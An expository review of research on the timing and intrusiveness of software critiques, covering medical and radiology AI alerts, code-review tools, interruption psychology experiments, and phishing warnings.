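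TraumaTIQ grew out of TraumAID, an expert system that displayed a complete treatment plan. Doctors had to leave the bedside to use an early version of TraumAID in an emergency room. They complained that much of the plan matched what they already intended to do, and that they could not easily see which parts deserved attention. TraumaTIQ takes the orders given so far, infers what the doctor is trying to achieve, and compares this with TraumAID's plan. It comments only if a difference seems likely to matter. In Gertner's design, a nurse who already records the team's actions would enter the information, leaving the doctor free to work.

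Gertner tested TraumaTIQ on the records of 97 real cases, which three trauma surgeons had also reviewed. It produced 48.3% of the comments that only one surgeon had made and 70.27% of those that at least two had made. It also made many comments that none of the surgeons had, partly because nobody had asked them to list every error. On average, the program took little more than half a second to work out a new plan and a critique, so it could comment before most orders took effect.

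This evidence supports the content of the critiques more than their timing. The patients had already left the emergency room, so no doctor saw the comments during treatment. The records did not show when doctors had given their orders, so Gertner had to leave comments about the sequence of actions out of the comparison. The study could not show whether doctors would have withdrawn bad orders in time.

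### Unfinished work that looks wrong

Early criticism is difficult because incomplete work and faulty work can look the same. In Argo/UML, for example, a new class has no name until the designer types one. Similarly, half a line of code will not compile, but a programmer who is still typing it does not need to be told. Some of Saff and Ernst's students complained that the tool they were using kept reporting compilation errors they already knew about.

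Omissions are especially hard to judge early. A doctor who has not ordered a chest X-ray may have forgotten it or may be about to order it. TraumaTIQ's critiques matched the surgeons' less closely for omissions than for wrong actions, even though the cases were complete. When two or more surgeons noted the same omission, the program reported it only about half the time. Gertner points out that there are many more possible omissions than possible wrong actions, because the list of things a doctor did not do is much longer than the list of things the doctor did.

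People also think by doing things that look like mistakes. Mokhtar and colleagues did not treat touching or lifting a wrong block as an error because of research by Kirsh and Maglio on "epistemic actions", such as moving an object to make a problem easier to see. Bob might put the dishwasher against the far wall for a minute to see how much room this leaves for a table. If the machine criticised this immediately, it would tell him something he already knows and does not yet care about.

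The kitchen example shows roughly how many needless messages are worth tolerating. Bob saves 40 minutes if he hears about the dishwasher immediately instead of at completion. If each needless message takes him half a minute to read and dismiss, 80 of them cancel that saving. If each one takes two minutes because he also has to find his place again, 20 are enough. When nothing else depends on a fault, reporting it immediately saves no rework, so it doesn't make up for even one needless message.

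A critic can avoid many of these messages by checking early only for faults that adding to the design will not fix. For example, a kitchen plan without a sink may just be unfinished, but adding furniture will not correct a plan that has two dishwashers when the client asked for one.

The tangram program uses a rule of this kind. It divides each animal into two parts, such as the head and the body, and stores how many pieces of each type belong in each part. For example, moving another small triangle to the head is a mistake if the head already has at least as many as it needs, not counting any piece in the person's hand. The program does not criticise a missing piece, because the person may add it later. It also does not criticise someone for turning or shifting a piece within the correct part.

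Saff and Ernst's tool similarly distinguished broken code from unwritten code. It labelled a failing test as a regression if the test had passed before, and as unimplemented if it had never passed. At the start of the first assignment, 45 of the 49 tests failed because the students had not written the code yet. Students were much less likely to know about a regression already, so the tool could list regressions first.

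Such rules stop the critic from pointing out things that are missing, but Bob needs to know if he finishes a plan without a sink. The end of a stage is a sensible time to tell him. Once he says that the appliances are in place, the sink is clearly missing rather than still to come, and he has not yet fitted cupboards into the space where it should go.

### Letting the person judge first

There is also reason to wait even when the machine is right about the state of the work, because someone who hears its opinion first may stop looking for other answers. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer that comes to mind. Committing to an answer before hearing the machine's opinion may prevent this, as it perhaps did for the laboratory staff in Guerlain and colleagues' antibody experiment.

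In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw an AI's verdicts alongside the X-ray. The other eight entered their own answers first, then saw the AI's verdicts and could revise their answers.

In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported a flagged finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The early group followed the AI more closely whether it was right or wrong. The study looked separately at findings on which radiologists usually agree, because their correct answers are the most reliable. On these, radiologists who saw the AI first were more accurate when it was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was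 wrong (62% against 66%). Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% for the early group and 90% for the late one.

Those who judged first hardly changed their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the number on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. Many refusals were correct, because only 52% of the AI's flags matched the majority verdict of the radiologists who had labelled the images. But the AI was more accurate overall than either group, at 94%, so those who judged first must also have rejected some good corrections. They found the AI's advice less useful than the other group did and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first had kept them from anchoring on the AI's answers, but it may have made them too attached to their own initial answers.

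The groups were small, and earlier experiments had produced mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who answered first relied less on wrong advice, and their own earlier study in which the order made no difference. They had expected the extra step to slow the radiologists down, but found no difference in the time taken.

The AI in this experiment was also only partly a critic. It showed its assessment of all 33 findings, including where it agreed with the radiologist, and left the radiologist to notice the differences and decide which mattered. A critic can instead wait for the person's judgement and comment only if it strongly disagrees.

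Radiologists in Germany's breast-screening programme have used a critic of this type. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's X-rays independently, and each could choose to use viewing software that included an AI. The AI identified about 1.5% of examinations as highly suspicious but did not show this at first. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, an alert called the safety net appeared, marked the suspicious area, and asked the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion.

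| Outcome in the AI-supported group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI software | 260,739 |
| The AI found the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist judged them normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman returned for further tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

The safety net ran after the radiologist had reached a conclusion, so it could omit the alert if the radiologist had already noticed the problem. Alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, and radiologists accepted 48% of them. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The timing also meant a mistake was easy to correct, since nobody had yet told the woman that her result was normal.

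Uptake was far higher than among the veterinary radiologists, but timing cannot explain the difference, because both groups made their own judgement first. The safety net appeared only for the most suspicious images, pointed to a specific place, and required an answer. The possibility of missing a cancer would also make most people look again.

Eisemann and colleagues state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, since a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous, so some women may have received treatment they did not need. It is also unknown how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were false alarms and how many were cancers that the radiologist overlooked twice. Follow-up over two to three years should help settle this.

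The radiologists' first judgements were not completely independent either. A separate feature tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as "normal" in the worklist, so a radiologist who opened an untagged one knew the AI had not cleared it. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, but the difference reflects both features together. Radiologists also chose when to use the software, and the company that makes it employed some of the researchers.

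The AI's quality matters as well as its timing. According to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, older programs that marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays led to more recalls, more biopsies and longer reading times without finding more cancers.

### When a late critique comes too late

The safety net runs after a radiologist has made a judgement that takes a minute or so. An engineer may work on a design for months, and a critic that checks only the finished version will often recommend changes that nobody wants to make. FRAMER's users had this problem when they consulted its critics only at the end. Silverman and Mezher (1992), in *Expert Critics in Engineering Design*, drew the same conclusion from building critics. Existing programs mostly checked a design in one batch after the engineer had finished, and Silverman and Mezher judged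 this too limited and too often frustrating for users. They thought the accepted theory of critiquing, which builders had widely followed, was wrong and was to blame.

People may ignore a late critique even when the repair is small, as Facebook found with a code checker called Infer. Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019) recount in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* that the company first ran Infer overnight on a whole codebase. The team behind Infer went through the list of reports and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost none were fixed, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

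The team then had Infer comment when a programmer submitted a change for review. Programmers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same as before. Distefano and colleagues give two reasons. Programmers who receive a report about old code have to leave their current problem and recall an earlier one, but at review time they still remember the change. Comments on a new change also go automatically to the person who wrote it, whereas the team had to guess who should deal with each item on the overnight list.

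This was a company's account of its own tool, and the switch changed more than the timing, because old code had also been running for a while and programmers may have reasoned that any serious fault would already have appeared. Still, a rise from almost nothing to over 70% is too large to dismiss. By the time of review, the programmer has finished a piece of work and believes it to be correct, so Infer does not flag half-written lines, but the change is not yet part of the product and other people have not built on it.

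A short delay can even be welcome when no further work depends on the fault. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing UX Evaluation Through Collaboration with Conversational AI Assistants*, studied 24 specialists who watched recordings of people using software and noted where they had trouble. An assistant suggested possible problems before they appeared in the recording, as they appeared, or afterwards. The timing did not significantly affect how well the specialists did the analysis, but they preferred and trusted the later suggestions more. Specialists who had already watched a scene could check a suggestion against it, and they could add a missed problem to their notes as quickly as if they had been told earlier. The study is only indirect evidence about critics, because the assistant pointed out problems in the software instead of criticising the specialists' notes. The specialists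 together also found more than twice as many problems as the assistant did.

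## What an interruption costs and when it costs least

When Bob is interrupted, he loses time reading the message and then finding his place again. Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of what causes this second delay and when it is shortest. But most of their experiments interrupted people with something unrelated to their work, such as a news story, so the results apply only partly to a critique, which is about the work itself.

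### How people lose their place

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) argues that goals are ordinary memories, which fade with time and compete with each other. Psychologists had long assumed that the mind keeps its goals in something like a stack, with the newest on top and the one beneath ready for use when the newest is done. If goals were stored that way, an interruption would delay a task by little more than its own length.

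In their model, every goal has a level of activation, and people act on whichever goal is most active at that moment. Activation (*m*) depends on how many times a person has called the goal to mind (*n*) and how many seconds have passed since they formed it (*T*):

$$m = \ln\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

Suppose Bob has placed the dishwasher, moved on, and is about to check whether the fridge door can open fully. In the model, Bob can recall a goal about ten times a second, so after he concentrates on the fridge for one second, that goal's activation is ln(10), or 2.30. Then a late message about the dishwasher appears, and Bob spends a second forming the intention to move it. The dishwasher goal is now at 2.30, and the fridge goal has dropped to 1.96. Ten seconds after the message appeared, Bob has thought of the dishwasher five more times while moving it, and the activations are 1.56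 for the dishwasher and 1.10 for the fridge. The dishwasher is still the stronger memory even though he has finished with it, but activation also fluctuates at random, so he may remember the fridge anyway.

To return to the fridge reliably, Bob needs a cue, something he sees or thinks of that adds activation to the older goal. The outline of the fridge door on the plan might work, but only if he noticed it while he was still thinking about the fridge, so that the two became linked, and if he sees it again afterwards. A cue linked to many goals is weaker, so the floor plan as a whole, which reminds Bob of everything he has to do in the kitchen, is less likely to bring him back to the fridge.

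Altmann and Trafton therefore stress the "interruption lag", the time between an alert and the interruption itself. When a phone rings, people have a few seconds before they answer to finish a small step or fix in mind where they were. A negotiated interruption lets people choose how long this lag lasts. A dialog that suddenly covers the floor plan removes the lag and hides the cues.

That last step applies the model to critics, which none of these researchers were studying. Altmann and Trafton tested the model against existing data on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs while remembering a series of intermediate goals, but they only predicted the effects of interruptions. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) later interrupted people solving a similar puzzle, the Tower of London. People took longer to retrieve a goal when they had left it for longer and when the interruption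 was more complex, as one would expect if both fading and competition matter.

### Three seconds can be enough

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) tested how short an interruption can be and still do harm. They had 300 students repeat a sequence of seven steps whose initials spelled UNRAVEL. At each step the screen showed a letter and a digit, and the student made one choice about them. At U, for example, the student decided whether a character was underlined or italic, and at R whether it was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. Every six steps or so, a box appeared and the student had to type a few characters to clear it.

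When students were interrupted to type four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average, they resumed at the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with an error rate of 1.8% on the steps that followed. When they had to type only two characters, which took 2.8 seconds, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one.

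The interruptions disrupted only the first step that followed, and students who resumed at the correct step were no more likely than usual to make the wrong choice there. After the shorter interruptions, students resumed as quickly as if they had not been interrupted, so nobody could tell from hesitation that they had lost their place.

Fading cannot be the whole explanation, because typing two characters took no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step primes the next, and that looking away, even briefly, stops the priming.

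A critique that someone dismisses in three seconds could therefore cause a mistake, possibly one the critic does not check for. The risk should be greatest when people keep track of their progress only in their heads, as a nurse might when working through a procedure from memory. It should be lower for Bob, because his floor plan shows him which appliances he has placed. Altmann and colleagues point out that most earlier studies found that people resumed more slowly after an interruption but made no more errors. Many of those studies used richer displays, which may have let people take the time to work out where they had been.

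### The same message, halfway through or afterwards

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, measured the effect of an interruption's timing. Fifty people did short computer tasks, such as adding four numbers in their heads or filling in a form. Now and then a window covered the work, and they had to choose a headline for a news summary or decide whether to buy or sell shares, which took about 20 seconds. The window appeared about halfway through a task for half of the people and just after a task for the rest.

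The table lists the tasks from hardest to easiest, as the participants ranked them. The times exclude time spent on the message and come from the group that received messages mid-task. Annoyance scores could range from 1 to 25.

| Task | Seconds without a message | Seconds with a message halfway | Annoyance, message between tasks | Annoyance, message mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 31.5 | 39.1 | 10.3 | 17.2 |
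| Reading a passage | 45.9 | 49.3 | 10.2 | 13.4 |
| Counting words | 15.3 | 19.3 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Reading a tournament chart | 34.7 | 38.3 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Ticking matching words | 16.2 | 18.9 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Filling in a form | 31.3 | 32.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

Messages that arrived halfway through a task made it take 3% to 27% longer. Bailey and Konstan conclude that the delay tends to grow with the task's difficulty, but reading was harder than counting and was delayed much less. The delay seems to depend more on what people had to keep in their heads. Someone who looks away while counting or adding loses the count or the running total, whereas a passage of text stays on the screen and a half-completed form shows which boxes are empty.

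These comparisons are between tasks done by the same people. The two groups' average times did not differ significantly, though individual differences in speed could easily hide a gap of a few seconds.

People who received messages mid-task made about two errors in every ten tasks, twice as many as the other group. But they made no more errors on the tasks that were interrupted than on the rest. Bailey and Konstan infer that they made more errors overall because they expected to be interrupted and held some attention in reserve for the next message.

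If expecting an interruption causes errors, an unprompted critic might cause them even while it is silent. But the students in Corbett and Anderson's experiment made fewer errors when they expected their programming tutor to interrupt. The tutor interrupted only when they made a mistake, so they could avoid interruptions by taking care. Bailey and Konstan's participants could do nothing to prevent the news summaries that interrupted them. A critic that raises many false alarms is more like the news summaries, since careful work doesn't stop it from interrupting.

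Mid-task messages also made people more anxious. On a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, anxiety rose by about 12 points over the session in that group and by 6 in the other. People dealt with mid-task messages about 15% faster, although the difference was not statistically significant. Bailey and Konstan think they were hurrying to get back to work. Someone who hurried through a critique might close it without taking in what was wrong.

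Other experiments support the general picture, with exceptions. *Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) found that interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes impaired reading, visual search and monitoring, to different degrees. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found no overall harm to people's choices, perhaps because they remembered enough of what they had already learned. Bailey and Konstan also cite work by Speier and colleagues in which interruptions improved decisions when the workload was low and worsened them when it was high. An interruption does little harm to people doing undemanding work, and may even make them more alert.

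### Finding a natural pause

If the disruption depends on what people are holding in mind, a message should disrupt them least when they have just let go of it. Researchers locate such moments by showing observers a recording of someone at work and asking them to mark where one unit of activity ends and the next begins. Observers mostly agree on where these points are.

In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) had 25 people mark recordings of three computer tasks: correcting a document, summarising a short film clip, and finding a publication on a university website. Sixteen others then did the tasks while an experimenter watched their screens and triggered a full-screen news quiz at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment, a random moment, or not at all. In the editing task, the best moment was just after the person had corrected a spelling mistake or dealt with a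 comment, and the worst was during the correction. So a natural pause can be very small, and a critic that waits for one may need to hold its message for only a few seconds.

People felt less annoyance, frustration and time pressure when the quiz came at the best moments than at the worst, and they rated the program as more respectful of their work. How much less annoyed they were is unclear, because Adamczyk and Bailey report both a 56% rise from best to worst and a 56% reduction from worst to best, and a 56% rise is equivalent to a reduction of only 36%. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how soon people resumed them, although the log recorded events only to the nearest second.

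Good timing would probably help less with a real critic than it did in the experiment. In the film task, the worst moment was during the clip, so the quiz covered up what people had to summarise. The best moments were also significantly better than random ones only on time pressure. The comparison with random moments matters more to a designer, because a program that detects pauses would replace one that interrupts at arbitrary moments, few of which would be as bad as the experiment's worst.

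Iqbal and Bailey (2005) provide better evidence on resumption in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*. They chose when to interrupt by estimating how hard people were thinking. People interrupted at the task boundaries with the lowest workload resumed their work faster and were less annoyed.

Iqbal and Bailey (2010), in *Oasis*, also distinguish three sizes of pause, or breakpoint, with examples from programming. At a fine breakpoint, a programmer switches from editing code to compiling it. At a medium one, the programmer moves to another file in the same project. At a coarse one, the programmer leaves the code and opens a media player. Iqbal and Bailey's earlier experiments had found that interruptions were less disruptive at coarser breakpoints. However, a message may have to wait longer for one.

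In those experiments, people identified the breakpoints in advance. Oasis is a program that looks for them as they happen, using events on the user's computer and without knowing the task. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, report that their statistical models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling the three sizes apart. People were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications were held until a breakpoint than when they were delivered immediately.

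People don't stop thinking about a task the moment they finish it. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, people who received messages only between tasks found them more annoying after harder tasks, and one said that difficult work made them want a break first. Bailey and Konstan also cite experiments by Czerwinski, Cutrell and Horvitz, in which interruptions did more harm while people were evaluating what they had done than while they were planning or doing it. After Bob puts the last appliance in place, he may still be looking over the result, and a critic that comments as soon as he releases the mouse could interrupt him while he is finding the fault himself.

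### When the message is about the work

The news summaries and quizzes in these experiments were unrelated to people's tasks. A critique is about the task, and there are reasons to expect this to make it less disruptive, as well as reasons to expect the opposite.

An interruption should disrupt people least when the critique is about the goal they are pursuing at that moment. If Bob is still deciding where the dishwasher should go when he learns that it is too far from the sink, he doesn't have to set that goal aside, and the message gives him a fact he needs for the decision. In other experiments that Bailey and Konstan cite, notifications disrupted searches and led people to ask more often for a reminder of what they were looking for. A message that mentions the current goal would itself be a reminder, so it may even help people keep track of what they were doing.

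A critique can be about the work someone is doing but not about their current goal. Once Bob has moved on to the fridge, a remark about the dishwasher makes him set the fridge aside for another goal, just as a news summary would. The remark could do more harm than the summary, since an interruption can be more harmful when it resembles the main task (Gillie and Broadbent, cited in Iqbal and Bailey). One possible reason, based on Altmann and Trafton's model, is that the dishwasher and the fridge share cues, so looking back at the plan reminds Bob of both.

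The evidence for this danger is mixed. In the experiment by Altmann and colleagues, students who typed letters that were also possible answers in the main task made no more errors afterwards than students who typed digits. But copying four letters requires no thought about the task, so the result may not hold for a critique, which invites a new plan.

Relevant interruptions probably also prevent another kind of delay, seen in offices. Field studies that Iqbal and Bailey cite found that people take between 10 and 25 minutes to recover from an interruption, compared with a few seconds in the laboratory, probably because a person who stops to answer an email goes on to do other things before coming back. Bob is less likely to do this after a remark about his kitchen, since acting on it keeps him working on the plan.

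Even a highly relevant critique has other drawbacks. Bob has to read it, and if he disagrees, he has to work out why. He may also work less well because he knows another message could arrive at any time. Unlike a news quiz, a remark about his own design can also hurt his feelings.

Relevance also changes which pause is best. The coarsest break is ideal for a message about something else, because the person has put the work down, but that is a disadvantage for a critique. A programmer who has closed the project and opened a media player must recall the code before the critique makes sense. Facebook's programmers had this problem with overnight reports about old code. Iqbal and Bailey found that the right size of break depended on a notification's content. A critique probably belongs at a fine or medium break, after the person has finished the part in question and before they have forgotten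 it.

### Offers to review code

Committing a change looks like a break of this kind. The programmer has finished a unit of work but still remembers it well. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* has some evidence from ordinary working days on how programmers respond to comments at that point.

Fifteen professional developers worked on their own projects for five days in an editor made by the software company JetBrains. The editor's assistant offered help with code quality 229 times without being asked. Developers could open, dismiss or ignore each offer.

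| What had just happened | What the assistant offered | Number of offers | Opened | Dismissed or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer committed a change | A review of the change | 155 | 52% | 48% |
| The developer typed an ambiguous request | Guidance and suggestions for improving the code | 35 | 46% | 54% |
| The developer declined an edit by the AI | The reasoning behind the edit, or an alternative | 39 | 31% | 69% |

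Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that came after a declined edit. The researchers conclude that timing is critical, and that developers respond well to offers at the boundaries of the work but badly to offers in the middle of it.

The figures for ambiguous requests do not fit that conclusion well. Developers who had just asked the AI to change some code were also mid-task, yet they opened the offer almost as often as they did after a commit. The gap of six percentage points is about two of the 35 offers. Only the offers made after a declined edit stand out, and those came when the developer had just refused help from the same assistant. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement". A second offer might be just as unwelcome if it came after a pause.

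Only the offers made after a commit came as a pop-up and led to a review of finished code, so the study cannot show how developers would have reacted to the same review at a different time.

Developers' comments suggest that the commit suited a critique for reasons beyond low mental load. One explained that after committing they were still in the frame of mind of wanting to submit good code. In interviews before the field study, another developer described writing code and improving it as separate jobs, and said, "Reviewing should happen after I've written something and feel it's ready for review." On this account, a critique is useful at a commit because it helps developers judge their code when they already intend to do so. A pause before lunch might leave a developer's mind just as free without making a review any more welcome.

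Opening an offer also does not mean changing the code. Going by the percentages, developers opened roughly 109 of the 229 offers. The researchers timed 33 chats that started from an unprompted offer and ended with the developer accepting or copying a suggestion. If those were all such chats, developers took suggestions from about 14% of offers. In the survey afterwards, only 27% of developers rated the suggestions as reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. One complained that the assistant summarised the commit and presented the summary as suggestions.

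In the same timed chats, developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to a suggestion when the assistant had started the exchange and 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. The researchers take this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand.

A simpler explanation is that the requested suggestions were different from the offered ones. When developers asked for help, 42% of the suggestions they used were example snippets, which they had to adapt, compared with 15% when the assistant made the offer. Most of the others were patches they could apply directly. People also tend to ask about problems they find hard, while an assistant reviewing a commit may suggest many small improvements. And because the timings cover only suggestions that a developer accepted or copied, the averages leave out those that someone read, puzzled over and rejected, which are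 the ones that waste the most time when they come from a critic.

Interest in the reviews offered after a commit did not fade over the five days, but the number of machines in use fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the last. If the developers who found the offers most irritating stopped first, interest among those who remained could hold steady even as patience across the whole group declined.

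Some developers said the assistant had caught things they had missed. One had followed a library's instructions without noticing that loading a file might fail. To protect privacy, the researchers did not collect the code or the assistant's comments, so they could not count such faults or tell how many of the dismissed offers would have revealed one.

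## How forcefully a critique should demand attention

Some of the developers who ignored an offer to review their code may have missed a real fault. A more forceful critic could put its comment in a dialog box that blocks the editor until the developer responds. The message about Bob's dishwasher could appear the same way. He would see it, but he might not think about it, and the interruption might make him worse at planning the rest of the kitchen.

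### Four ways to interrupt someone

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, distinguishes four ways for a program to interrupt. An interruption can be immediate, such as a dialog box, or negotiated, such as a red underline. It can also be mediated, where a go-between, such as a program that estimates how busy the person is, decides when to deliver the message. Finally, it can be scheduled, where the program holds its messages and delivers them at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes. The last two methods mainly concern timing, and either could use a dialog box or a small mark in the margin.

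McFarlane compared the four methods by interrupting 36 people playing a video game. Diplomats jumped from an embassy, and the player moved a team of stretcher-bearers to bounce each one to safety in three places. In each four-and-a-half-minute trial, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 matching tasks appeared. For each task, the player chose which of two shapes matched a third, sometimes by colour and sometimes by form. The matching task hid the game, which kept running.

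In the immediate version, each matching task appeared at once. In the negotiated version, a 150-millisecond flash announced each task, and the player pressed a key to show or hide it. The mediated version counted the diplomats on the screen and generally held tasks back until there were few. The scheduled version delivered tasks every 25 seconds. In every version except the negotiated one, players had to clear all waiting tasks before they could see the game again, so once a task appeared, the mediated and scheduled versions were as intrusive as the immediate one.

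McFarlane used nine measures of how accurately, efficiently, completely and promptly people worked, and asked which version they preferred. The table gives some of the results. Methods that share a cell did not differ significantly.

| Aim | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Doing matching tasks promptly | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Leaving few matching tasks undone | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
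| Finishing a matching task quickly once it is on screen | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
| Pleasing the player | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

McFarlane gives one player's scores as an example. The player saved 80 of 118 diplomats without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 each with immediate and mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones.

Negotiation probably worked best because players could wait for a lull. McFarlane noticed that some players seemed to keep track of the hidden game in their heads. They moved the stretcher-bearers to where the next diplomat would land, then fitted in a single matching task. Others waited until the screen was almost empty and then cleared the whole queue. The mediated version also looked for lulls, by counting the diplomats on the screen, but this was evidently a poor substitute for the player's own judgement, since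 players did not save significantly more diplomats with it than with immediate interruptions.

But players put off the matching tasks and left more of them undone. McFarlane therefore recommends immediate interruptions when small differences in promptness are critical, and negotiated ones otherwise. Seventeen players ranked the negotiated version first, but five ranked it last. Deciding when to deal with a message takes some effort, and McFarlane cites work by Katz in which people sometimes preferred an immediate interruption for that reason.

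Pop-ups might do less harm as critiques than they did in McFarlane's experiment, where the matching tasks had nothing to do with the game and players could not pause it. Bob can pause his work on the kitchen plan to read a message, and the message is about the plan.

### Red circles and pop-ups

*Impact of Interruption Style on End-User Debugging* (Robertson, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) came closer to testing this. In the experiment, 38 business students had 35 minutes to find and fix the errors in one spreadsheet and 22 minutes for another. The students could set a permitted range for a cell, and the program calculated the ranges of cells that depended on it. For example, if someone works between 0 and 40 hours a week at $10 an hour, the weekly pay must be between $0 and $400. The program drew a red circle around any value outside its range. It also circled conflicting ranges, which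 could reveal a faulty formula.

For 16 students, the red circles and other small signs were negotiated interruptions, meaning that students could carry on working or hover over a sign for an explanation. The other 22 had the same signs and explanations, but each new message also appeared in a dialog box that they had to close. They received an average of 46 pop-ups, about one every 75 seconds.

Robertson, Lawrance and Burnett (2006), in *Impact of high-intensity negotiated-style interruptions on end-user debugging*, later added a group of 15 students who saw no pop-ups but had much more conspicuous signs. The circles blinked, the icons were larger, and some came with text. Students could still keep working without responding.

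| | Plain signs | Conspicuous signs | Plain signs and pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes before setting a first range, first spreadsheet | 13.4 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Questions about ranges answered correctly | 67% | 43% | 46% |
| Errors fixed per minute, first spreadsheet | 0.202 | 0.193 | 0.205 |
| Errors fixed per minute, second spreadsheet | 0.263 | 0.198 | 0.206 |
| Students' confidence predicted how many errors they had fixed | Yes | No | No |

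The 2004 paper gives a rate on the second spreadsheet of 0.163 for the pop-up group and 0.264 for the group with plain signs. Robertson and colleagues corrected the pop-up figure in 2006 and reported that the difference was still statistically significant. The corrected table gives 0.206, but its footnote gives 0.263, which would leave almost no difference. The footnote is probably a mistake, since students with pop-ups fixed 11.2 errors in total and those with plain signs fixed 13.

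Pop-ups got students to try the ranges sooner, but students with pop-ups understood less. This was not because they read fewer explanations, since each group opened the optional ones about 150 times. The two groups did about equally well on simple questions, such as what a red circle around a value meant. The gap came mainly from questions about how ranges pass from one cell to another, which students needed to understand to trace an error to its source. Robertson and colleagues had expected pop-ups to help students learn, because tutoring programs often explain things at the moment a student needs them. To explain the result, they suggest that people learn more from an explanation they have looked for themselves.

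Students with plain signs also had a better idea of how well they had done. In the other two groups, students' confidence did not predict how many errors they had fixed, so a student might hand over a faulty spreadsheet believing it to be correct.

Lost time does not seem to explain the pop-up group's slower progress. On the second spreadsheet, students in that group performed about 65 actions each, compared with 62 in the group with plain signs. But they edited formulas less often (10 times, compared with 16) and more often pressed a button that generated test values (16 times, compared with 11). Editing a formula often means keeping in mind how several cells affect each other, whereas pressing the button requires almost no memory. Robertson and colleagues propose that students who kept losing their train of thought turned to "local, shallow, problem-solving strategies". Pressing the button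 could also set off more pop-ups, so these strategies may have led to more of the interruptions that encouraged them.

This explanation fits Altmann and Trafton's account of how interruptions weaken memory for goals, but Robertson and colleagues recorded what participants did and did not test their memory. The pop-up group may have edited fewer formulas only because they had found fewer errors to fix.

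Conspicuous signs seem to have done much the same harm as pop-ups, even though students could ignore them. One student deleted 21 of the 22 ranges the program had suggested, apparently to stop them blinking, and later answered only the two easiest questions correctly. A count of clicks would make this student look very responsive. How intrusive a signal is depends more on whether people can bear to leave it alone than on whether they can carry on working.

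The comparison has a serious weakness, because Robertson and colleagues did not assign students to the groups at random. The group with plain signs came from an earlier experiment. Its students had a similar background to the pop-up group and the same tutorial, although a non-native English speaker read it to the pop-up group. The students with conspicuous signs took part in a different term, had less experience with spreadsheets, and had to scroll to see all of one spreadsheet.

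The pop-ups were also not all critiques. Some introduced features, and others announced ranges the program had guessed. Most of these guesses were wrong, because the program used them to make students curious about ranges. Interrupting people with wrong guesses every minute or two is a harsh test of interruption, and pop-ups about real errors might do better. Each student took part for only about an hour and a half, and the effects might fade with more practice.

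### When the right response is simple

A forceful critique works better when people can respond correctly without much thought. To heed a phishing warning, for example, they only have to leave the page. Egelman and colleagues found that forceful warnings often got people to leave, but that one design worked much better than another.

| Warning | People tested | People who gave details to a fake site |
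|---|---|---|
| Firefox: dialog over a dimmed page | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer: full-screen warning | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer: small box | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The forceful warnings in Firefox and Internet Explorer both made people choose between leaving and continuing. But Internet Explorer's full-screen warning looked like the one the browser showed for less serious problems, such as an expired security certificate. Half the people who saw the full-screen warning said they recognised it, compared with a fifth of those who saw Firefox's, and people who recognised a warning were less likely to read all of it. One explained, "Oh, I always ignore those". People used the browser they already had, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

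Internet Explorer's small box is weak evidence against quiet signals in general. It could take five seconds to appear, and if people had started typing by then, their keystrokes closed it. Two of the ten people never saw it. A red mark that stayed beside the password field might have worked better.

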